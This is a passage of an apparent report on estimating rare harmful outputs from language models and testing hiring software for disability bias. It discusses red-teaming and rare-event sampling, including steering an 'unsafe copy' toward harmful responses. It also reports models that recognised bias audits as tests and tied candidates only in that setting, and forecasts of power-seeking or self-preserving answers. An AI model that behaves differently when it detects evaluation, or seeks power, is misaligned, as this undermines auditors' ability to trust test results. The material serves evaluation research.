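Much rarer failures appear with many more tries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests to five models without any tricks to get around refusals. They compared one response at temperature zero with 10,000 responses at temperature one.

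| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: one response | Requests with at least one harmful answer: 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures depend heavily on the judge, which was another model. If a judge wrongly marked one safe response in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of perfectly safe requests would appear to have failed at least once. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. But the same judge assessed all five models, so its errors alone are unlikely to explain the gap between 18% and 99.5%.

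Sampling three responses to each prompt is a reasonable way to learn a model's usual behaviour, but it often misses rare failures. Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single responses from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict of 20 responses to the same prompt. They agreed 92.5% of the time, and using three responses raised agreement to 95%, so the paper recommends at least three. But a majority verdict counts a prompt as safe even if two of its 20 responses are harmful. At that rate, three responses would all be harmless 73% of the time.

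### Forecasting from the most failure-prone queries

Testers cannot run a billion queries before releasing a model, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate failure rates too low to observe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a query can have a measurable chance of producing a harmful response even if its first response is safe. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Their method measures it for a few hundred queries and uses the highest values to predict the highest value among many thousands of queries.

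The method rests on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. It converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

For the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall along a straight line. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor. In the following illustration, the factor is two thirds:

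| How unusual the query is | Its chance of causing harm | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues use the same line to calculate the share of queries whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold and the probability of at least one harmful response if the model answers every query once.

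The researchers tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions from which Anthropic had trained them. Forecasts that used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst among 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. Some misses were very large, so the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

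Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a model can calculate without generating any text. This takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with real responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would cause harm more than half the time. The researchers also tested ordinary use, with system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for jobs such as sales or medical assistance. They forecast how many of these prompts would lead the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was about one order of magnitude, compared with four for the bell curve.

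The forecasts depend on only ten queries, so a different test sample can change them considerably. They also assume that users will send the same mix of queries as the tester did. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when that mix changes, as it will if people adapt their requests to get around refusals or start using the model for something new. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, but a year of public use can involve a million times as many or more.

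### Sampling methods of 2026

The forecasts need a failure probability for each query, and measuring a very small one by repetition is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal signals, which makes harmful responses much more common. They then collect responses from the copy and give each harmful one a weight:

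weight = probability of the response in the real model ÷ probability in the unsafe copy

The sum of these weights, divided by the number of responses, estimates the real model's failure rate. For example, if 50 of 500 responses from the copy are harmful, and each is a thousand times less likely in the real model, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Measuring that rate directly would take tens of thousands of responses. In the experiments, importance sampling matched the results of direct testing with 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

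That comparison excluded requests for which 10,000 ordinary responses contained no harm, which made up 73% of the requests for Phi-4. By the rule of three, 10,000 harmless responses imply a failure rate below 0.03%, but the rate could still be one in 10,000 or one in a trillion, so nothing confirms the method's lowest estimates. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside auditors of commercial models seldom have.

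The most useful finding for an auditor is that ordinary rewording can change a request's estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, a rewording raised Phi-4's estimated risk from about one in a million to 19%. Testing one wording may therefore reveal little about how a model will respond to the next person who asks for the same thing.

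The researchers then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the risk in the other 70%, with good results. But they divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both parts. The test shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting the risk from new requests.

Liu and colleagues do not use the unsafe copy. Their method, weighted ensemble sampling, starts many responses at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the unfinished responses, at first by the model's internal state and later by how harmful they appear. It then duplicates responses in groups with few and discards some from groups with many. Each response has a weight, and the method adjusts the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the responses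 that turn out to be harmful, and it is correct on average however the groups are chosen.

In tests on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 responses per prompt, the estimates for three harmful requests missed the reference rates by 14%, 16% and 26%. Angell and colleagues' method missed by 31%, 44% and 129%. The reference rate for the last request came from about 25 harmful responses in 10,000, so chance alone could make it 20% too high or too low. The reference rate in a test on a small story-writing model, about one in 80,000, was also uncertain because it rested on only 13 toxic stories. The best versions came within 1% of it, but that closeness is partly luck, and individual runs varied by more than the rate itself. The best version needed about half as many samples as direct testing, which is useful but would not make one-in-a-billion failures practical to measure.

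The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues reused their samples after lowering the threshold for counting a story as toxic, which made toxic stories nearly seven times as common. Their best estimates stayed within about 2% of the new rate, while two methods that steer towards harm, including Angell and colleagues', missed by about 60%. Those two methods were aimed at the original kind of harm and produced few samples of the stories that only the new definition counted as toxic. An evaluator who learns from a complaint that a seemingly harmless response hurts some users would face the same problem.

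Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a technique from physics. They cut a finished text at a random point, let the model rewrite the rest, and usually keep the new version if it scores higher on the property of interest. Repeating this thousands of times produces texts the model would almost never write, and a statistical correction then recovers their true probability. They tested the method on a model trained on children's stories, with unreadable text as the failure, and measured outputs orders of magnitude rarer than four million ordinary samples could reveal. Some of the most extreme consisted of one syllable repeated dozens of times. The researchers warn that longer runs could change the rarest estimates substantially, though probably not their order of magnitude. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the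 failure, because a yes-or-no verdict can't distinguish rewrites that are closer to failure from those that are further away.

An estimator can also return zero for a failure that does happen. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that methods that search through possible inputs often return zero for the rarest events. Common measures of accuracy become infinite or undefined when the estimate is zero, so they designed one that stays finite and lets the user decide how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it.

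That choice changed which method did best. The paper's own estimator divides a rare event into a chain of more common steps, much as a one-in-a-million chance is six successive one-in-ten chances. It was the most accurate, or nearly so, when both kinds of error were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, an older method did better because it tended to overestimate. Both methods work on a model's internal signals and can count patterns that no real text would produce. The experiments used very small models and defined a failure as a single word, so they are better evidence about how to compare estimators than about how well any of them would work on a current chatbot.

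### Failing anyone at random, or the same person every time

Benchmarks and group audits both report averages, which can hide concentrated harm, and both are imprecise when counts are small. Zero failures in 1,000 responses and zero selections among thirteen applicants are each consistent with a wide range of true rates. But a benchmark counts responses, whereas a selection rate usually counts people, and this difference matters when the same people use a system repeatedly.

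Two hypothetical systems each fail in 0.1% of uses. The erratic system has a 0.1% chance of failing at every use, whoever the user is. The selective system always fails the same one person in 1,000 and never fails anyone else. The table gives the expected results when a million people use each system 20 times.

| | Erratic system | Selective system |
|---|---|---|
| Total failures | 20,000 | 20,000 |
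| People who have met at least one | 19,800 (2.0%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
| People who have met at least two | 190 | 1,000 |
| People who have met 20 | 0 | 1,000 |

Each person has about a 2% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰) of at least one failure from the erratic system. That system affects about twenty times as many people as the selective one, so it is worse when a single failure can be catastrophic, as with dangerous medical advice. The selective system is worse for screening job applications, because a person who loses all 20 applications is shut out of work, while losing one is a setback.

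Suppose an erratic system fails every user 0.1% of the time, while a selective system always fails the same 0.1% of users. A test that takes one response from each of 1,000 randomly chosen users has a 37% chance of finding no failures with either system. A larger test of the same kind would measure the 0.1% failure rate more precisely but still could not tell the systems apart. Testing the same person again after a failure can, because the erratic system has a 0.1% chance of failing that person again and the selective system is certain to.

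Real systems fall between these extremes. The language-model studies found failures concentrated in particular prompts, but none recorded who would send them. If everyone occasionally sends such a prompt, the harm is spread across users. If the failures depend on how a person writes, however, the same person could be harmed repeatedly. For example, someone who dictates through speech-recognition software may produce the same unusual phrasing every day. This risk is plausible, but these experiments did not test it.

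Hiring software is usually closer to the selective system, because a scoring model with fixed rules always gives identical answers the same score. The repeated rejections in the pymetrics records fit this pattern.

### Which remedies carry over

The rule of three works for group harm if the auditor counts people instead of uses. Suppose 50 people use a system 20 times each without a failure. If the system fails at random, those 1,000 uses put its failure rate below 0.3%. If it always fails certain people, the auditor has only 50 independent observations, and those people could make up as much as 5.8% of users. An auditor who doesn't know which is true should report 5.8%.

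Auditors can also borrow the practice of repeating a failed case from AI evaluation, and it takes little effort. If an applicant's form fails to submit, the employer can ask them to try again with the same equipment. A second failure is strong evidence of a persistent fault, even though no comparison between groups could detect a fault that affects only one person.

Auditors can use a method similar to importance sampling when choosing whom to test. Screen-reader users were 0.5% of applicants in the earlier example, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about five. An auditor could instead recruit 100 of them, then multiply their failure rate by 0.005 when calculating the overall rate. If the tool failed all 100, the audit would report both a 100% failure rate for screen-reader users and their contribution of half a percentage point to the overall rate. This requires the auditor to suspect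 the right group beforehand and to find 100 willing people, who can't be generated by computer overnight as 100,000 queries can.

Parulekar and Liu's adjustable scoring would also be useful in a group audit. An auditor could state how many false alarms would be acceptable to avoid missing one case of exclusion, and set the threshold from that number instead of using the usual 5% significance level.

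Forecasting from the riskiest queries does not work for a selective system. The method of Jones and colleagues requires at least ten queries with a measurable chance of failure, and a smooth increase in risk among them. With a selective system, almost everyone in the test has a failure probability of exactly zero, so there is no trend to extrapolate. The person the system does fail has a probability of one, and may have nothing in common with the people it came closest to failing. Treviranus describes a population like this, with needs scattered far from the centre and from one another.

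Sampling more responses to the same inputs does not help either. Ten thousand responses to one user's prompt can reveal a one-in-10,000 fault in the erratic system, but they will reveal the selective system's fault only if that user is one of the people it fails. For the same reason, retrying or taking a majority vote of several responses removes almost all of the erratic system's failures but does not help the people the selective system fails.

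Weighting failures by how common they are can make this problem worse. Yu and colleagues' formula is a sensible way to estimate the number of failures in real use. But requests about self-harm make up only 0.05% of conversations in their data, so their weighted failure rate would be 0.05% even if the model failed every one. A developer who set priorities by that figure alone would put the people in the smallest groups last. Yu and colleagues partly guard against this by recommending that benchmarks also measure severity, but by severity they mean how bad a failure is, not how often it happens to the same person.

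A developer with usage records can measure that directly by counting failures per user. Both systems in the example have 1,000 failures per million uses, but about 190 users of the erratic system would have at least two failures, compared with 1,000 users of the selective one. The count requires a reliable way to recognise a failure and records that link each person's uses, which raise the privacy problems already described. It will also understate harm to people who give up, because they leave few records or none.

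## Tests built to find failures: matched pairs and red teaming

An audit of past decisions depends on who applied, who got far enough to be scored, and who told the employer about a disability. A tester who invents the applicants avoids these limits. They can make the group as large as they like, and they know which applications mention a disability without anyone having to disclose one.

### The matched-pair test

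*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the method to labour economists. They sent real employers fictitious applications that differed only in one sign of a protected characteristic, most famously a distinctively white or Black name, and compared the replies. To test résumé-screening software in the same way, a tester can follow five steps:

1. Take a résumé and a job description of the kind the tool handles in real use.
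2. Make a copy with one added sign of disability, such as membership of an association for deaf students, and change nothing else.
3. Submit both versions, many times if the tool's output is partly random. If the tool sees them side by side, swap their order.
4. Submit two identical copies as well, to learn how often the tool treats the same résumé differently by chance.
5. Repeat with other résumés and jobs, and compare the results within each pair.

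Comparing within pairs makes the test more powerful because each résumé serves as its own control. Suppose a tester submits 200 résumés, each in a plain version and a version with a sign of disability. The tool makes the same decision about both versions of 170 résumés, selects only the plain version of 25, and selects only the disability version of five. If the sign of disability made no difference, each of the 30 split decisions would be equally likely to go either way, and a division at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur about 0.03% of the time. If the same selection rates had come from two unrelated groups of 200 people, a gap at least as large would occur by chance about 1.7% of the time.

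The tester can also choose résumés that the tool normally selects. If the tool then rejects the disability version in all five pairs, the one-sided p-value is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. The selection-rate audit in the earlier example needed fourteen rejected applicants to reach significance. The five pairs must come from different résumés, because submitting one pair five times measures only how the tool treats that résumé.

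### Experiments on résumés that mention disability

*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this kind on GPT-4. The researchers used a real advertisement for a student researcher and the CV of one of their own team, a graduate student in computer science. They made a disability version of the CV by adding a leadership award, a scholarship, a place on a panel and membership of a student organisation, all related to disability. These are achievements, so a fair ranking should put that version first. The researchers also tried a customized GPT-4 instructed to avoid ableism and apply principles of disability justice. The table shows how often the standard and customized GPT-4 each ranked the disability version first in ten trials.

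| Disability named in the CV | GPT-4 | Customized GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| "Disability" in general | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

The 25% average covers a range from zero to 50%. The instructions more than doubled the total but made no difference for depression, so an employer who checked only the average would have overestimated how much the instructions helped some applicants.

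Ten trials per condition is very few. Comparing autism with blindness, the two extremes among the named conditions, gives a p-value of about 3% before any correction for picking the extremes. Every trial also used the same CV and job. When Glazko and colleagues submitted two identical CVs, GPT-4 declared a tie in only seven of ten trials, so some of the variation was noise. But its written explanations sometimes described the disabled candidate's research as narrower, although both versions listed the same research.

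Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, tested the disability question on application forms. They gave five smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, three candidates with the same name, sex and race, and told the models that the candidates had similar qualifications. One candidate had answered yes to the disability question, one had answered no, and one had declined to answer. In about 102,000 samples across 16 occupations, every model chose the candidate without a disability most often. Declining to answer did not protect candidates. Two models preferred the candidate who declined to the one who disclosed a disability, but GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate who declined least often.

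This design overstates the effect that the answer to this question would have on an ordinary shortlist. The models had to pick one of three candidates who differed only in that answer, so even a slight preference could decide every case. With so many samples, statistical significance is also a poor guide to the strength of the preference.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, ran a much larger experiment with 29 models and 177 occupations. They generated 100 candidates for each occupation and made eight versions of each, covering every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates. The candidates in a pair also differed in their qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to isolate the effect of disability:

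log odds of choosing A over B = b × difference in disability status + effects of sex, race, qualifications and order

For the 20 instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and human preferences, *b* was −0.066. That multiplies a disabled candidate's odds by 0.94. Between two otherwise equal candidates, the models would choose the disabled one about 48.4% of the time. Detecting that difference from 50% with 80% power takes about 7,200 such choices. A tester can generate that many, but few employers could find them in their records. Even if they did, an impact ratio of 0.94 would pass the four-fifths rule.

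Human employers did far worse in past experiments, giving disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses. The comparison is loose because those employers answered individual applications, while the models had to choose between two. Still, it suggests that replacing the software with a recruiter may not help. Wang and colleagues worry more about scale, since many employers may use models with the same tendency.

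They also compared ten models before and after instruction tuning. The tuning made the disability penalty about two and a half times as large, while increasing the models' preference for women and Black candidates. One possible reason is the training data. In the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, a model with public training data, content advocating equality for disabled people was 34% less common than similar content about gender and 40% less common than that about race.

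The 6% penalty is an average. Its size and direction varied between models, and it was larger in occupations that employ more disabled people. The experiment could not compare types of disability because each résumé included only whether the candidate reported a disability.

### Differences between disabilities

*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) did vary the type of disability, but studied harmful language rather than selection. The researchers had six models write 2,820 conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate for a teaching or software job. Some candidates were blind, some were autistic and some had cerebral palsy. Another model, which the researchers had checked against expert judgements, labelled eight kinds of harmful language. It found at least one kind in 99.7% of conversations about disabled candidates and in 43.3% of those about a candidate with no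 stated identity.

Part of that gap follows from the definitions, since a conversation can hardly generalize about a disability that nobody has mentioned. The differences between disabilities are more useful. Conversations about blind candidates more often described technology as a way to fix them, while those about autistic candidates more often described them as having extraordinary abilities. A combined harm rate close to 100% for every group would not show these differences. The study did not measure whether such language changes who gets the job.

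Studies of advice show the same problem with averages. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) compared the advice models gave with and without a statement that the user was autistic. The statement changed the advice significantly in 36 of 72 combinations of model and stereotype, when chance would produce about four. With the statement, models were about 2.4 times as likely to recommend declining a social invitation. In scenarios about honesty, the statement made Gemini 2.0 Flash more likely to recommend telling the truth and Qwen 3 235B less likely. Averaging the two models' results would cancel out some or all of the effect.

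*AccessEval* (2025) has a good design for comparing disabilities. It rewrites each of 234 neutral questions for nine categories of disability, so a difference between categories cannot come from one having harder questions. None of these studies applied that design to hiring decisions on a large scale. The evidence on selection by type of disability is still Glazko and colleagues' ten trials per condition.

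### When the test produces the result

A model may recognise a matched-pair test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, using names to signal race and sex. When the models ranked four copies of one application under different names and could declare ties, they did so every time. They also tied copies that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked what the request was for, they answered that it was a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. A tie in these conditions is therefore little evidence of how the models would rank real applicants.

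The researchers therefore also varied the quality of the applications, while giving each race an equal share of strong and weak applications and of each position in the list. Models rarely recognised this version as a test. No racial difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but candidates listed first ranked 0.11 places higher on average. This was roughly twice the largest demographic difference, though both estimates were too uncertain to show that the effect of list order was really larger. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend using several question formats and planting a known disparity to check that the test can detect it.

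Recognition of the test cannot explain all the results on disability. Kamruzzaman and Kim's test was very obvious, and their models still preferred the candidate without a disability. But those models were smaller and older, and had no option to declare a tie. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) treats a tie as the correct answer for equally qualified candidates, and an even split as the fair result when the tool must choose. It also includes pairs in which one candidate is clearly better, to catch tools that look fair because they cannot tell candidates apart.

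A test can also fail because its question is too easy. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), most models shortlisted every candidate when asked for a yes or no, so there was no variation to measure. To detect a small penalty, a tester should therefore include some résumés near the tool's cut-off, where the penalty could change the decision.

The sign of disability used in a test can also mislead, as a study of sex and race suggests. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, changing names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive wording to signal sex and race. Five models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. When the researchers kept the descriptive wording the same, the name, title and pronouns accounted for only a third to three fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect. The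 rest came from words such as "decisive" and "empathetic".

Glazko and colleagues' four additions also combine several signals, so GPT-4 may have reacted partly to signs of advocacy. The researchers did check that it didn't penalize extra awards unrelated to disability. A tool can also fail to detect the sign of group identity. When Keita and colleagues checked for this, models correctly identified the intended group in only 48% of the Native American versions. Testers should confirm that the tool has detected the disability before treating equal scores as a good result.

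### Red teaming with the people affected

A matched-pair test needs a specific suspicion, such as that a tool penalizes deaf applicants. Red teaming is a broader search in which testers try to make a system fail. *STAR* (2024) describes it as an umbrella term for methods that probe a system adversarially to find its possible failures. Testers can use ordinary requests as well as malicious ones, because an ordinary question from a disabled user can also produce a dangerous answer.

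In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) developed such a test at Microsoft. More than 100 disabled people took part in five workshops on how AI systems had failed them. Disabled contributors then helped define twelve categories of harm and could veto any they did not recognise. Red-teaming practitioners and disability experts wrote most of the 175 prompts (94 adversarial, 81 benign) by hand. One benign prompt is a question about how a blind person can cook an egg without seeing it. Advice to touch the hot pan would count as physical harm.

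The team collected 525 responses from Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4. Two evaluators, drawn from a group of four with experience of disability, judged each response without knowing which model had written it. They disagreed on 27% of the responses, most often on identity-related advice and the denial of rights, and a fifth person settled those cases. The final harm rate was 23.6%. Two automated detectors of harmful language caught only 1% and 2% of the responses that the evaluators considered harmful.

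This scoring method also has weaknesses. The fifth person, a red-teaming expert with no experience of disability, flagged fewer subtle harms than evaluators whose own disability matched the case. The evaluators could not cover every disability, and no one on the team had direct experience of being Deaf or hard of hearing.

Harm rates were 37.3% for prompts about vision, 30.0% for hearing and speech, and 17.5% for neurodiversity and learning. The overall rate doesn't show these differences, but the models may not be the cause of all of them. Most prompts did not have a matching version for every disability, so those about vision may have been more likely to provoke a harmful answer. Still, the gap persisted within each model and in nine of the ten kinds of harm that applied to vision. Rewriting the same prompts for each disability, as *AccessEval* does, would better show how much of the gap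 comes from the models.

Testing for harm against one's own group can be distressing. In Kim, Lim and colleagues' *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people who had attended regional Korean universities tried to provoke stereotypes about such graduates. They used their experience of discrimination to devise effective test strategies and gained a sense of agency, but also reported stress and negative thoughts about their group. The researchers had excluded applicants with signs of trauma, so an unscreened group might fare worse. Disabled testers could face similar distress, and an organisation that relies on them should budget for support as well as pay.

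Automation can reduce this exposure. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) has a model rewrite existing prompts from the viewpoint of invented experts or ordinary users. This produces many variations with little effort, but a model playing a screen-reader user can draw only on what it has learned about such people, so the method is better suited to extending a disabled tester's cases than to replacing the tester.

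### Directing repeated tests

A tester with many prompts but limited time must decide which to repeat. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sent 5,694 safety prompts to two small models, five times each. They trained another model on the results to predict from the prompts' wording and meaning which were likely to fail. They then ranked the prompts that had shown no failures and checked the ranking against a separate run of 150 responses per prompt.

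For Qwen 2.5 7B, 4,923 prompts had passed all five attempts, and 790 of these failed at least once in the longer run. The tenth of prompts with the highest predicted risk contained 25.4% of those hidden failures. For Gemma 3n, the top tenth contained 18.7%. Random selection would have found about 10% for each model. The prediction model never trained on prompts with the same intent as those it ranked, so it was doing more than recognising new wordings of a familiar request.

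A much simpler method, ranking prompts by their similarity to those that had already failed, did nearly as well for Qwen. A tester of hiring software could do the same by hand. If a calendar on an application form does not work with a screen reader, the tester could try the form's other unusual controls next. However, the remaining 90% of prompts still contained about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures, and a fault unlike any known one would rank low. That would be a serious gap for the widely scattered needs Treviranus describes, so some tests should still use randomly chosen cases.

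### What a clean result can prove

When testers find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how rare the harm would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* expresses this as a theorem. It compares two hypotheses, that a system causes harm at an elevated rate *p* and that it does so at a lower, acceptable rate *s*. A clean result in *n* trials multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

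[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − s)]ⁿ

The closer this figure is to 1, the less the result proves. Suppose *s* is half of *p*, the tester can run at most 100,000 trials, and a clean result counts as informative only if it at least halves the odds. The theorem then gives a minimum harm rate of about 1.4 in 100,000. For any rarer harm, a clean result from that many trials or fewer is uninformative, however varied the prompts. A companion theorem shows that 100,000 trials are enough for a clean result to be informative about any harm above that rate.

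If a system has a harm rate of 0.1%, the chance of testing it and finding no harm falls below 5% only after about 3,000 trials. The paper calls this chance the risk of false certification and gives the number of trials needed for other harm rates.

| Harm rate | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

Running 299 test prompts on a language model is easy. Ruling out a 1% fault rate among screen-reader users by the same standard is much harder, because it would require testing with 299 people with independently chosen equipment.

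All of these figures assume independent trials. Prompts written from one template tend to pass or fail together, which reduces the effective number:

effective trials = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 299 prompts provide about as much information as 157 independent ones. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the last response, has run only one trial by the paper's count. A second trial requires another tester to start from the beginning.

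One such trial can still provide strong evidence. If an expert would find a fault in 90% of unsafe systems and raise an alarm about 10% of safe ones, finding nothing divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If the expert would instead raise an alarm about 85% of safe systems, the odds fall by only a third. Testers can measure the detection rate by trying their methods on a system with a known fault, such as a form deliberately made unusable with a screen reader. They also need to test a working form to measure false alarms.

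### Beyond the reach of a constructed case

A matched-pair test detects whether a tool reacts to a sign of disability. It keeps work history and test answers the same, which also removes many of the ways disability puts applicants at a disadvantage. A tool may ignore the word "depression" and still reject people for the employment gaps that depression can cause. Testers can vary the gap instead, or submit identical answers with twice the response time. They then have to decide whether any difference in how the tool treats the two versions is justified, which no statistical test can settle.

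Résumé tests also send text straight to the model, so they miss barriers like the inaccessible form that made 150 of the 200 screen-reader users in the earlier example give up. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon acknowledge that tests of text alone probably underestimate the harm, because disabled people often reach a model through screen readers, voice control or switches. Interactive assessments need their own tests. Glazko and colleagues cite an analysis of 400,000 people who took such an assessment, which found the vendor's bias controls effective for users of colour-blindness, dyslexia and ADHD accommodations. That is encouraging for those three groups, but it does not show that the controls work for people who needed an accommodation the vendor did not offer.

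Testers can only try the cases they think of. None of the résumé experiments tested a stammer or a missing hand, for example. Workshops with disabled people, like those for *DisaBench*, widen the range of cases, but people a system shuts out completely may not know what went wrong.

Constructed cases also do not show how common a harm is. The 23.6% harm rate in *DisaBench* depends on the mix of prompts its creators chose, so it does not mean that disabled users get harmful answers almost a quarter of the time. Estimating how often they do requires the usage weights or rare-event estimators described earlier.

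A reproducible failure shows that a defect exists, even if the tester does not know how common the failure is. The application form that fails twice on the same equipment, described earlier, is an example. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* makes the same point with numbers. If a test has a 1% chance of reporting a failure that the system cannot produce, a reproduced failure makes the odds that the system can produce it 100 times higher. A clean result hardly changes those odds if the failure is rare.

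Reproducing a failure takes more care when a tool's output is partly random. One rejected résumé could be chance, so the tester should show that the version mentioning a disability repeatedly does worse than the original, while identical copies show no such gap. The vendor may reply that the case is artificial or that few applicants resemble it. That is a fair argument for treating the repair as less urgent, but the vendor can still use the case to find the cause and rerun it after the repair to check that the fault is gone.

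## Evidence from single cases: complaints, the legal test and public registries

Testers can reproduce a defect, but a rejected applicant can sometimes show, without comparing groups, that a real person lost an opportunity because of it. The applicant has to explain how the harm happened, which is information an impact ratio never contains.

### What one case has to establish

The explanation covers what the tool measured, how the disability changed that measurement, and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an employer tests applicants' knowledge of tax rules with 40 questions. Applicants have 30 minutes to type their answers and need 28 correct to pass. An applicant with limited use of her hands types 22 answers before the time runs out, all correct, and fails. She then answers a second version aloud, with new questions, and gets 36 right.

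The test measured how many correct answers a person could type in half an hour. Her disability slowed her typing, so she left 18 questions unanswered. The second result shows that she would have passed a test of knowledge alone, since practice is unlikely to have added 14 correct answers. This conclusion requires no data on other disabled applicants and would hold even if all of them had passed.

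Other results could have shown that slow typing was not why she failed. If she had answered all 40 questions in time and got 22 right, slow typing would not account for her score. If she had got only 24 right when answering aloud, she would have failed either way. Passing would not have guaranteed her the job. If the employer hires one in ten of those who pass, she lost a place in the next round and perhaps a 10% chance of being hired.

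If a second test is impossible, a recording of the first may substitute for it. When software has transcribed an interview and scored the text, the employer can ask a person to transcribe the recording correctly and run the new text through the same scoring model, which gives a matched-pair test on a real applicant's answers. If the score rises from 55 to 75 and the cut-off was 70, the transcription errors caused the rejection. But the applicant cannot run this test, because the employer and the vendor hold the recording, the model and the cut-off.

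### The screen-out rule

The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts selection criteria that screen out disabled people or tend to do so, and it protects a single person as well as a class. The EEOC explained how this applies to hiring software in *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022). Screen-out happens when a disability lowers a person's performance on a criterion, or stops them from meeting it, and they lose a job opportunity as a result.

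Screen-out is unlawful if the person could perform the essential functions of the job, with a reasonable accommodation if the law requires one. The employer can defend the criterion by showing that using it in that case was job-related and consistent with business necessity, and that no reasonable accommodation would have solved the problem. A separate defence covers safety requirements.

One of the EEOC's examples is a video game that tests memory and requires a score of 90%. A blind applicant may have an excellent memory but fail because they cannot play the game. The employer may well have evidence, based on averages, that the game measures memory accurately for most people. The EEOC warned that a tool validated this way can still be wrong about a particular disabled person.

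In another example, the test result is accurate but the prediction based on it may be wrong. An applicant with post-traumatic stress disorder scores badly on ignoring distractions and would struggle in a noisy office. But the law may entitle them to a quiet workstation or noise-cancelling headphones. A model trained on employees who work in ordinary conditions cannot predict how well this applicant would work with those changes.

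The EEOC also addressed vendors who call their tools "bias-free". This usually means that the vendor compared average results between groups, such as races or sexes, and adjusted the tool to narrow the gaps. The EEOC explained that doing the same for disability would not rule out screen-out, because one disabled person may do badly even if others do well. In the earlier example, a tool rejected all 50 screen-reader users while disabled applicants as a whole had an impact ratio of 1.00. The vendor could truthfully report parity, but any of the 50 who could do the job might still have a claim.

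The EEOC has since withdrawn its documents on AI and employment discrimination, after executive orders by President Trump, the trade news site HR Dive reported in 2025. The 2022 document had no legal force and only explained the existing statute, so the screen-out rule still applies. But employers and applicants have lost a plain explanation of how the rule applies to software. They have also lost practical advice, such as the EEOC's suggestion that an applicant with a poor rating ask to be reassessed in another format. Reassessment could correct the result and provide the missing evidence of how the applicant would have been rated in a different format.

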